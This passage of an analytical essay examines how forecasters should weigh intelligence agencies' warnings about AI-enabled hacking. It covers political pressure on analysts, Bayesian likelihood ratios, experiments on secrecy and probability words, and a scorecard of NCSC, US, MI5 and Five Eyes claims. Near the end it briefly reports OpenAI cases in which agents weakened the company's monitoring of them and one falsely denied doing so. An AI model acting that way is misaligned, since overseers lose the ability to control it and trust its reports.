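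Agencies have an incentive to keep quiet mainly about specific weaknesses they can use, so an agency's silence about a particular flaw is weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. This incentive hardly applies to general dangers such as "AI will make attackers faster", where the agency has nothing to lose by speaking and may gain a bigger budget.

### The dismissals of 2025

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the US intelligence agencies in joint assessments, judged that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. According to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*, the council wrote that the government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with" the gang. President Trump had claimed the opposite to deport Venezuelans under an eighteenth-century wartime law. A week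 after the assessment became public in May, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience.

Gabbard's office told the Associated Press that she had dismissed the two officials because they opposed Trump, but gave no examples. It said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence to justify the firings, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

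In June the press obtained the Defense Intelligence Agency's preliminary assessment of American air strikes on Iran. The assessment found that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, according to The Durango Herald, while Trump had called the programme "completely and fully obliterated". In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, as Military Times reported in *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025). Officials attributed the dismissal to a "loss of confidence", according to Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025). Warner (2025), in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner*, accused the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test".

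New administrations often replace senior officials, and outsiders cannot be sure of Gabbard's and Hegseth's motives. But the effect on the remaining analysts depends on what those analysts believe about the firings. To please the president, an analyst would have had to overstate the threat from Venezuela and understate what remained of Iran's programme. A forecaster who assumes that political pressure always produces alarm would have misread the Iran case.

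The disruption continued on 19 June 2026, three days before the Five Eyes statement, when Trump installed Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte soon fired about six political appointees and sent several dozen career officers back to their home agencies. About 20 people had already left the National Intelligence Council or lost their posts there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, denied that these were mass firings and called the cuts a step in the right direction.

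The June signatories did not work for Pulte's office. But the council would normally write a joint American assessment, with probability words and room for dissents such as the State Department's objection to the nuclear claim in 2002. With fewer people to write such assessments, the public is more likely to get statements like the one in June.

### The politics of AI in 2026

The June warning suited the US government's policy. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) reports that a week earlier the State Department had put export controls on Anthropic's Fable for fear that attackers could use it. No American signatory risked a superior's anger by saying that powerful models help attackers. The other four governments had just lost access to Anthropic's newest models, so they may have had reason to stress how much defenders needed such tools. Berger also quotes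 the Financial Times' complaint that the signatories had not made clear what their own governments were doing to make their countries safer.

The president's tone had changed by 14 September, when Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported. An American agency that publicly warned of such a danger that month would have contradicted the president a year after the dismissals. A warning about AI-assisted hacking would have been safer for the agency, since Trump's remark was about extinction. Then on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence. Clayton's office now had a job that would grow with the danger, and so a reason to overstate it. The same warning from the same officials would therefore have been stronger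 evidence in late September than in late October.

Few of the historical warnings clearly went against the interests of the agencies that issued them. The NSA's correction of SHA-0 did, because the agency had to admit a fault in its own design. So did the assessments of Venezuela and Iran, although the agencies had not written either as a public warning. The NSA's advice of December 2026 to replace older encryption is a less clear case. An eavesdropper should prefer people to keep weak codes, but the agency addressed the advice to the owners of classified American systems, which it wants to protect. AI companies had also already found the weaknesses, so the agency gave up less by revealing them.

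### Incentives borrowed from AI companies

An honest agency can still pass on someone else's bias. US officials said in December that AI companies had privately told them about the encryption weaknesses, and Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos months before. A company gains customers and investors when people think its models are exceptionally powerful. If an agency only repeats a company's claim, its warning is no better evidence than the claim itself.

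Seeming dangerous also has drawbacks for companies. In April Anthropic advertised its models' ability to find software flaws, and by June the government had barred foreigners from using the newest ones. Later claims of the same kind are somewhat more believable because companies now know they can lead to restrictions. An agency can remove much of the bias it takes on from a company's account by testing a model itself, though the company may still decide which version to hand over and when. Agencies would help readers a great deal by stating whether a warning rests on their own tests or on a company's account, which the June signatories did not do.

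### How a known bias changes the likelihood ratio

Suppose an agency's evidence on each threat looks alarming, ambiguous or reassuring. If the threat is real, the chances are 50%, 40% and 10% respectively. If it isn't, they are 10%, 40% and 50%. The agency must publish either a warning or a reassurance for each threat. It always warns on alarming evidence and reassures on reassuring evidence, so pressure affects only the ambiguous cases. Without pressure, it warns in half of them. Under pressure to warn, it warns in all of them, and under pressure to reassure, in none.

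| Pressure on the agency | Warns if threat is real | Warns if it isn't | Ratio for a warning | 20% forecast after a warning | 20% forecast after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 37% | 10% |
| To warn | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 31% | 5% |
| To reassure | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% | 12% |

A warning deserves less weight if the agency was under pressure to warn, because it may have acted on ambiguous evidence. If the pressure was to reassure, a warning deserves more weight, because only alarming evidence could have led the agency to issue it. Likewise, a reassurance from an agency under pressure to warn deserves more weight, and it lowers the forecast to 5%. Stronger pressure would make warnings less useful still. If the agency warned even on reassuring evidence, its warnings would be equally likely whether or not the danger was real (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they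 would be worthless as evidence.

Forecasters who know that an agency is under pressure, but think pressure to overstate and pressure to understate are equally likely, should average the rates for the two. That gives 70% and 30%, the same as for an agency under no pressure. In this example, a general suspicion that agencies are political is therefore no reason to discount a warning. To adjust for pressure, a forecaster needs some evidence of its direction, such as a recent firing, a new budget or a policy that the warning supports.

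Misjudging the direction of the pressure can cause large errors. Someone who starts at 20% and thinks an agency is defying pressure to reassure will move to 56% after its warning, but if the agency was really under pressure to warn, they should have moved only to 31%. The June statement belongs in the row for pressure to warn, because its American signatories were supporting their government's policy and all six signatories wanted companies to spend more on security.

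## Experiments on how people treat secret evidence

Budgets and political pressure affect what an agency publishes, and readers then make mistakes when they interpret it. Researchers have measured some of these mistakes in experiments with intelligence analysts, students at military colleges and members of the public.

### The secrecy heuristic

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) argued in *The Secrecy Heuristic* that people use secrecy as a heuristic, or quick rule of thumb, for judging quality, so they think better of the same information if they believe it was secret. In the first of their three experiments, participants considered hypothetical foreign policy recommendations and gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

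The psychologists described the other two experiments in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times. In one, participants read two real government papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council. The papers took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The psychologists chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. Most participants thought the "classified" paper, whichever it was, had more accurate and better-reasoned information.

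In the other experiment, all the participants read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some were told it had been secret until recently, and others were told it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret found it more accurate, useful and important. They also thought the National Security Council had acted more wisely in relying on it.

*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey 2013) gives averages for only one experiment, in which secrecy had a small effect. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the quality of secret information at 7.46 on average and that of public information at 6.93. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a twentieth of the scale.

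Dick Heuer, a former CIA officer who wrote about the psychology of intelligence analysis, objected in a comment on Richey's article that this might not be a bias. He argued that calling it one would require showing that classified reports are less likely to be right than public ones. Another commenter replied that participants had given different ratings to the same information. Both had a point, but the participants didn't know that the psychologists had assigned the labels at random, and in ordinary life a classified document may well come from someone with better access. The experiments therefore show that people give weight to secrecy, but not that they give it too much. The classified prediction market did about as well as a public one on questions that the news covered, so secrecy probably deserves little weight on such questions.

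Participants in these experiments could also read the whole document and judge it for themselves. Readers of a public warning see only the conclusion, and may give more weight to the secrecy of the evidence because they have little else to judge by.

Visible gaps can make people more suspicious instead. Nyhan (2021) tested whether releasing official documents could refute conspiracy theories among Dartmouth College undergraduates. Complete documents consistently reduced belief in the theories. Documents with passages blacked out had a smaller effect or none, whether or not participants were prone to believe in conspiracies. These results are compatible with those of Travers and colleagues, who showed people material that was no longer secret. Nyhan's participants could see that the government, which was itself under suspicion, was still hiding something. An agency that warns without showing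 its evidence is also still hiding something, and readers may take the secrecy as a sign of quality if they trust the agency or of a cover-up if they don't.

People's reactions to secrecy also depend on the reason for it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes an experiment that varied the government's justification for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but they accepted it more readily when it protected sensitive information than when it shielded the government from criticism at home. Agencies usually say they are protecting sensitive information. *Unnamed but Reassuring (2024)* draws on two survey experiments to argue that when unnamed officials reveal part of a secret, the public may become more willing to support military force because people infer that the policy will succeed. These experiments measured approval, and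 people can approve of an agency's secrecy without having any reason to think its evidence is good.

Professional analysts also have trouble when a good source says something implausible. Many grade reports with the Admiralty Code, which uses a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. An A5 report is an improbable claim from a completely reliable source. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, asked analysts to judge the accuracy of graded reports twice. The analysts' two answers differed more when the letter and the number conflicted than when they agreed. A forecaster who hears a surprising claim about AI from a respected agency is in a similar position, and might well judge it differently a week later.

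### What readers think "likely" means

Official scales tie probability words to ranges of numbers, but few readers of a warning know the scales. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. According to one, the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the analysts had in mind.

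Wintle and colleagues then measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. The American scale defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%. If a participant answered 1–15%, the two ranges shared 10 points (5 to 15) of the 19 they covered together (1 to 20), an overlap of 53%. Participants who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%, compared with 66% for those who saw the official range in brackets after the word. A link to the full table, or a pop-up that showed the range, made little difference. In earlier research on climate reports, readers opened such a table only one time in eight.

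This measure penalises readers who give a narrow range inside the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data with a measure that doesn't, and reached the same conclusion. They also described an experiment in which 1,202 people read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast said half of them were either "likely" or "unlikely" to survive (or, in some versions, to die). It used NATO's scale, which defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. When participants saw only the words, the median estimate for both was about 50%.

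Many participants seem to have answered 50% because they had no idea, which makes the result less absurd than it looks. Without them, the medians fell inside the official ranges. The forecast was also confusing because it is hard to picture an event in which exactly half of the people survive. But readers who saw numbers had much less trouble with it.

Intelligence analysts understand words like "likely" better than the public does, though not perfectly. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants, on what "likely" and "unlikely" mean in numbers. The first included 41 intelligence analysts. Participants gave a best estimate and the lowest and highest values at different points in the session. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others gave incoherent answers, such as a best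 estimate of 70% for "likely" but a range of 75 to 90%.

Both groups also confused probability with confidence. Low confidence should widen the range of probabilities a reader considers, not lower the estimate. But Irwin and Mandel found that confidence terms shifted people's estimates up or down more than they changed the width of the ranges. Someone making this mistake would lower a 65% forecast on hearing "low confidence".

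Vague words leave room for other things to influence how readers interpret them. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that interpretations depend on how severe or memorable the danger is, and other researchers have blamed part of the mismatch on prior beliefs such as political views. Such factors may also have influenced the analysts who read secret reports for Stastny and Lehner.

### Officials who see words and officials who see numbers

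Some analysts avoid numbers because they fear that a figure would make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers, and on 3,017 paid online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to foreign security forces. Half saw probabilities in words (for example, that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location), and the others saw them as numbers ("65 percent"). Everyone rated their support for the action, and for waiting to gather more information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

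| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when they saw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10, easily due to chance |
| 199 officials | One version of the hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people from Mechanical Turk | All three | −0.45 |

Numbers therefore did not make people reckless. The 199 officials also became more willing to wait, and their average rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But the first group of officials barely reacted overall, so it is safer to say that numbers do no harm here than that they make officials cautious. Support may have dropped because participants thought "likely" meant more than 65%. Confusion about the figures doesn't seem to explain the drop, because participants who saw numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

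Agencies issue public warnings to get people to act. If companies respond more strongly to "likely" than to "65%", an agency has a reason to prefer the word, even if its analysts have a number. This extrapolates from the experiments by Friedman and colleagues, whose participants were deciding on military operations rather than security budgets.

In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven probability words. To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers replaced each word with the average percentage that other participants linked to it on that question, and rounded the percentages to the same values. Participants who used percentages were more overconfident, especially those who were less accurate in general. Friedman and colleagues had suggested a possible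 reason in advance. Someone who is nearly sure may start from 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas the phrase "very likely" covers everything from 80% upwards.

Forecasters who use Bayes' rule have to start from a percentage, so this is a reason to distrust extreme priors. Training like that in Friedman's later survey can reduce the problem.

### What false alarms do to the next warning

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested in a laboratory task whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. Participants decided repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that turned out not to need it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability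 Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants, false alarms had a moderate effect on their willingness to take precautions, and people responded best to warnings that came with a probability.

US tornado warnings provide field data, since forecasters issue many of them and most are false alarms (74% in one five-year period). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties since 1986 across parts of the country with different false-alarm rates. Simmons explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that a tornado was more likely to kill people where recent warnings had more often been wrong. This finding is more relevant than a game about salt because it concerns real deaths. But false alarms were not randomly assigned, and a statistical analysis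 can adjust only for measured differences between places.

By 2017 tornado forecasters had raised their threshold for warnings. They issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and left people less time to take shelter. Simmons still saw merit in the change. Intelligence agencies face the same choice when they decide how likely a threat must be before they warn about it.

Survey evidence suggests otherwise. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked residents of the southeastern United States how they responded to tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say that they took shelter. Respondents mostly didn't know their county's false alarm rate, and they thought warnings were more accurate than they really were. Those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

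Lim and colleagues asked people about their own behaviour, and people may claim to be more careful than they are, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted casualties. Even so, the survey raises a problem for any cry-wolf effect, because people can't learn from false alarms they don't notice. Tornado warnings are easy to check, since the tornado either arrives within the hour or doesn't. The Five Eyes statement of June 2026 gives no date for what it warns about, so it can't clearly become a false alarm. A forecaster who feels that the agencies keep crying wolf about AI may be remembering headlines rather than failed forecasts.

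### Errors to expect in oneself

Forecasters are likely to count secrecy twice. A forecaster who starts at 20% and applies an agency's likelihood ratio of 3 reaches 43%. Multiplying the odds by a further 1.5 because the evidence is classified raises that to 53%, but this increase is unjustified because the ratio of 3 already includes whatever the agency learns from secret sources.

A false alarm is a reason to give an agency's next warning less weight, but not to ignore it. Suppose a forecaster thinks an agency is equally likely to be the cautious one or the eager one from the earlier example. A warning should then raise a 20% forecast to 32%. Suppose that warning proves false. The eager agency warns of 60% of unreal dangers and the cautious one 20%, so the probability that the agency is the eager one rises from 50% to 75%. Its next warning should still raise a 20% forecast to 29%. Even if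 further false alarms made the forecaster certain that the agency was the eager one, its warnings would still raise the forecast to 27%.

Vague words cause a less obvious error, because readers tend to find their own opinions in them. Suppose two people read in June that "the timeline is not years, it is months". One already thinks it 80% likely that unskilled criminals will soon be using AI to find unknown software flaws. She takes the sentence as agreement, triples her odds and moves to 92%. The other starts at 20%, decides that the agencies only meant that companies should install updates faster, and stays at 20%. The two are now further apart, and each believes that the agencies agree with them.

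## AI warnings checked against what followed

People can disagree for years about what a vague warning meant, but events sometimes show who was right. British and American agencies have published enough warnings about AI since 2024 for a first check. The NCSC issued assessments in January 2024 and May 2025. American agencies cover AI in an annual threat assessment for Congress, most recently U.S. Intelligence Community (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented that edition to the Senate in March, and ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) contains her remarks. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), the yearly speech by the head of Britain's domestic security service, covers AI at the end. The most recent warning is the June 2026 statement by ASD and its partners.

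The table lists their main claims. A claim is too vague if two careful readers could look at the same events and disagree about whether it came true, and too early if its deadline has not passed. The percentages come from the British and American scales.

| Date | Agency | Claim | Stated probability | Deadline | Score in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | NCSC | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Almost certain (95% or more) | Jan 2026 | Borne out |
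| Jan 2024 | NCSC | AI will add to the ransomware threat | Likely (55–75%) | Jan 2026 | Too vague |
| Jan 2024 | NCSC | Attackers will find more advanced uses for AI before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | End of 2024 | Borne out: no known case |
| Jan 2024 | NCSC | Only well-resourced experts will make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely (80–90%) | Jan 2026 | Not borne out |
| March 2025 | US agencies | China has a strategy to become the leading AI power by 2030 | Almost certain (95–99%) | None | Borne out |
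| May 2025 | NCSC | The biggest change will be in finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly likely (80–90%) | 2027 | Borne out so far |
| May 2025 | NCSC | AI will shorten the time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation | Almost certain (95% or more) | 2027 | Too early |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Attackers will develop fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely (25–35%) | 2027 | Too early |
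| Oct 2025 | MI5 | Autonomous AI may evade human control | None | None | Too vague |
| March 2026 | US agencies | AI has the potential to influence cyber operations | None | None | Too vague |
| March 2026 | Gabbard | AI will accelerate cyber threats | Likely (55–80%) | None | Borne out so far |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes | Models will exceed industry expectations and transform cyber capabilities | None | "Months" | Too vague, but probably right |
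| June 2026 | Five Eyes | Attackers already use AI to move faster | None | Present | Borne out |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes | Organisations that delay will face growing risk | None | None | Too early |

Only the NCSC gave both a probability and a deadline, and it did so seven times. Its forecasts are therefore the only ones in the table that anyone could score strictly.

### The NCSC's forecasts

The first forecast could hardly have been wrong, because NCSC analysts wrote that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks but did not say by how much. A few scam emails made more convincing by AI would have been enough to confirm it. Nobody can count the attacks that happened only because of AI.

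The press office made a stronger claim about ransomware than the analysts did. The analysts wrote that AI would help novices break into systems, and that this would "likely contribute" to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. The NCSC press release was headlined "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI", without the analysts' "likely". If the police had shut down the largest gangs and the threat had fallen, the headline would have been wrong, but the analysts could still have been right that AI contributed to the ransomware that remained.

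The NCSC's forecast was most clearly wrong about who would benefit. In January 2024 its analysts thought it highly likely that sophisticated uses of AI would stay limited to attackers with good training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking. In March 2026, Gabbard gave the Senate one example of an AI-assisted attack, an extortion campaign of August 2025 against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Her description matches a case that Anthropic published in August 2025, in which a criminal used the company's ordinary coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations. Anthropic called the criminal sophisticated, so the NCSC was right that hacking skill still mattered. But the criminal needed no training data, because Anthropic had already trained the model. Some of the NCSC's sentences on this point cover only the period "to 2025", and a lenient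 scorer could say that the forecast held until then.

In the earlier assessment, NCSC analysts expected AI to help most with phishing and other ways of tricking people, and expected "minimal uplift" in malicious software for organised criminals. Sixteen months later, in May 2025, they judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from using AI to find software flaws and ways to exploit them. This was their best forecast. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) described AI as "measurably changing" the pace of both finding and exploiting flaws. Companies and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*).

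The May 2025 analysts also thought AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit publicly known flaws, which would hurt organisations that were slow to install updates. Google's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to attackers quickly building tools for high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in previously unknown ones. They thought attackers might be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, which shows what the update repaired.

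The time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation was already falling fast before AI models were much use for writing exploits. Google's Mandiant unit measured an average of 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023. Even if the time falls further, as forecast, that would not show that AI was responsible.

### Little credit for easy forecasts

The May 2025 assessment uses "almost certain" or "almost certainly" about nineteen times, counting repeats, and gives a probability below 40% only twice. Many of the near-certain judgements are close to truisms, such as that poor cyber security will give attackers more opportunities to misuse AI. An agency that makes many such forecasts will have an excellent record for accuracy without showing that it knows anything special.

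Suppose a forecaster thinks it 50% likely that the NCSC's analysts know more about AI than a well-read outsider. Assume for simplicity that if they do, all their forecasts come true, and that if they don't, their forecasts come true as often as the outsider would expect. Five forecasts that the outsider thought 90% likely would all come true 59% of the time even if the analysts knew no more than the outsider. Five successes therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and raise the forecaster's 50% only to 63%. A single success on a claim that the outsider thought 40% likely has a ratio of 2.5 and raises the 50% to 71%.

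So a forecast's score matters less than how surprising the forecast was. The NCSC's most surprising judgement was probably that flaw-finding would be the biggest change, but some public evidence already pointed that way. Google had announced in November 2024 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. An outsider who had followed that news might have given the NCSC's claim a probability of about 60%, which gives its success a ratio of about 1.7.

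### Warnings without a probability

McCallum gave figures for most of the threats in his speech. MI5 was investigating 35% more people for involvement in state threats than a year earlier, and had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran. He gave no figure for AI. He said terrorists were trying to use it for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and then raised "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems". He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". Because he made no forecast, it would be unfair to count this warning as a success or a failure.

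A member of the House of Lords submitted a question for debate in January 2026 about keeping AI "safe and controllable". The question, which the House of Lords Library reprinted in its briefing, quoted McCallum's phrase about autonomous systems but left out his cautionary remark about Hollywood. Anyone who read the warning only there would have thought MI5 was more alarmed than its head had sounded.

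Events have since moved towards what McCallum described. According to the Lords briefing, experts agreed that existing AI systems could not undermine human control. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases fall far short of a loss of control, but they involve the same kind of behaviour and came within a year of the speech.

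The American assessment of March 2026 was oddly mild on AI and hacking. It said that AI "has the potential" to influence cyber operations, more than two years after the NCSC had reported that attackers of every type were using it. Gabbard went further the same day, telling the Senate that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats. Press offices usually sharpen what analysts write, but her statement was also more informative, because "likely" has a defined meaning on the American probability scale. She also said that North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts "probably" came to $2 billion in 2025, so the agencies can evidently publish an uncertain figure about hackers when they have one.

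The National Interest (2026) rated the US assessment's account of general cyber threats highly but found it hedged on specific current operations. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that it left out disinformation, though McCallum had said five months earlier that states were using AI to manipulate elections. The NCSC's analysts, by contrast, had stated in 2025 that influence operations were outside the scope of their work. The US omission is weak evidence that the danger is small, because analysts may have avoided any subject that touched on elections after Gabbard's dismissals of 2025. They also attributed the threat to encryption to quantum computers and did not foresee the discoveries by AI that led to the NSA's warning in December.

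### June 2026: what models can do

The June signatories did not define "industry expectations", but AISI's published estimates can stand in for them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it raised that estimate to 5.9, and two newer models then exceeded both rates. By this measure, models had exceeded expectations before the agencies said they would.

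The signs since June point in the same direction. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the year's public records of software flaws, known as CVEs, had passed 100,000. Clubic, a French technology site, cited the security firm VulnCheck as saying that the 2025 total was less than half as large. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

A count of flaws is an imperfect measure of what models can do, because it depends on how many people look for flaws and report them, and it gives trivial flaws the same weight as dangerous ones. But a doubling within eight months is large, and it happened in the activity where Anthropic had said its Mythos models were exceptional. Finding more flaws still arguably falls short of "fundamentally transforming" cyber capabilities, so the claim scores as too vague, although most of the evidence favours it.

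In May the NCSC made a more specific prediction, that a wave of security updates was coming, and the wave arrived within three months. The NCSC had inferred this from Anthropic's public announcement in April, and a reader could have used its advice to decide how many staff to assign to updates.

### June 2026: what attackers did

According to Clubic, VulnCheck put the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much the same as before. But the number of flaws found has more than doubled. If the share has held steady, attackers exploited about 1,400 of this year's 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's.

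Google counts far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because its rules are stricter. It counted 127 in all of 2025 and 141 from January to August 2026, so the monthly rate rose by two thirds, from about 11 to about 18. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, which must be based on a different comparison. The counts differ by a factor of ten, but each implies substantial growth.

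AI's share of that growth is harder to measure. In July VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). One of the firm's researchers said that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it had no commercial reason to play the danger down. The figure may rise, because many of those flaws were only weeks or months old and attackers sometimes return to old flaws that victims never fixed.

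The amount of published exploit code is another possible measure, but a misleading one. Peterson (2026) wrote in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's team had reviewed more than 17,800 samples and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of the total for all of 2025. That is about 40% more per month than in 2025. But the team often found fake code written by AI, especially for flaws in the news, and the most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit. Counting entries without opening them would therefore greatly overstate how many exploits attackers had.

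These figures don't measure damage. One flaw in a popular program can expose more companies than a hundred flaws in obscure ones. Spies try to hide their break-ins, so victims may not discover a 2026 theft until 2028. The warning may also have prevented some harm, if companies followed the agencies' advice. It is therefore too early to judge the signatories' prediction that organisations that delay will face growing risk, and the absence of a catastrophe by December is only weak evidence against it.

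The same evidence bears on the earlier claim that within a year criminals without specialist skills will use public AI models to find and exploit unknown flaws. A forecaster who gave this claim a 48% chance after the June statement has since learned from Google that attackers are mostly exploiting known flaws. Suppose this finding was 70% likely if the claim will come true by June 2027 and 90% likely if it won't. The forecast should then fall to about 42%.

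Some press reports changed the June claim in a way that made it easier to check. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, reported a warning that models capable of serious cyber harm would be publicly available within months, but the signatories did not write that. If such a model comes out by next summer, the agencies will probably get credit for a forecast that journalists made.

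### What the public already knew

Most of the subjects in the table had reached the public by another route before the agencies spoke.

| Subject | Earlier public source | Agency warning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's aim to lead in AI by 2030 | Chinese government plan, July 2017 | US agencies, March 2025 | Over 7 years |
| AI that exploits known flaws | University researchers, April 2024 | NCSC, May 2025 | 13 months |
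| AI that escapes human control | *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | MI5, October 2025 | 9 months |
| Cyber abilities that grow faster than expected | AISI, February 2026 | Five Eyes, June 2026 | 4 months |

Richard Fang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known security flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. Without the descriptions it exploited only 7%. Three months earlier, the NCSC's analysts had written that AI would probably make exploit development more efficient, so they anticipated the direction of the result. But they expected the gains to go to people who were already capable, whereas in Fang's tests the model did most of the exploitation itself.

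Public forecasters also gave reasons for their views. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI progress. In the scenario, a leading company's model is a good hacker by about the end of 2025, because the training that teaches it to write code and use the web also teaches it to break into systems. In April 2026, a few months later than in the scenario, Anthropic announced that Mythos had unusual hacking abilities. *AI 2027* was a story without probabilities, but it was published 14 months before the June statement, and readers could see its reasoning and disagree with it.

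Government testers published more of their evidence than the agencies did. In its trends report of December 2025, AISI said that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It also found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving, as the House of Lords Library noted. In September 2025 CAISI compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. Outsiders could see which models CAISI had tested and on what. The comparison gave at least a starting point to anyone who wondered in June whether China secretly had a model equal to Mythos.

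If the June signatories had AISI's results in mind, their statement repeated public evidence in a form that nobody could check. It was still useful, because it reached company boards that had never heard of AISI, and well-informed readers learned from it that six agencies with access to more evidence had found no reason to contradict AISI. Only the second effect justifies changing a forecast, and only slightly.

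The agencies could add most on matters that outsiders cannot see, such as what foreign governments do with AI, but they have published very little on such matters. The best example is from January 2024, when the NCSC saw a realistic possibility (40 to 50%) that highly capable states had enough malware to train an AI model to write new malware that security filters would miss. Outsiders will probably never be able to check this estimate.

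To record how much weight they gave the June statement, a forecaster would have had to publish a probability for a dated claim just before 22 June and another just after. The reactions from CyberScoop, Gizmodo and IOActive discussed what the agencies meant and how rarely they speak together, but included no such pair. Even if a forecaster published one elsewhere, the cause of any change would be uncertain. Senator Warner's account of Mythos breaking into classified systems had come out eleven days before the statement, and the order barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models about a week before. Both contained more new information than the statement.

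### Reassurances

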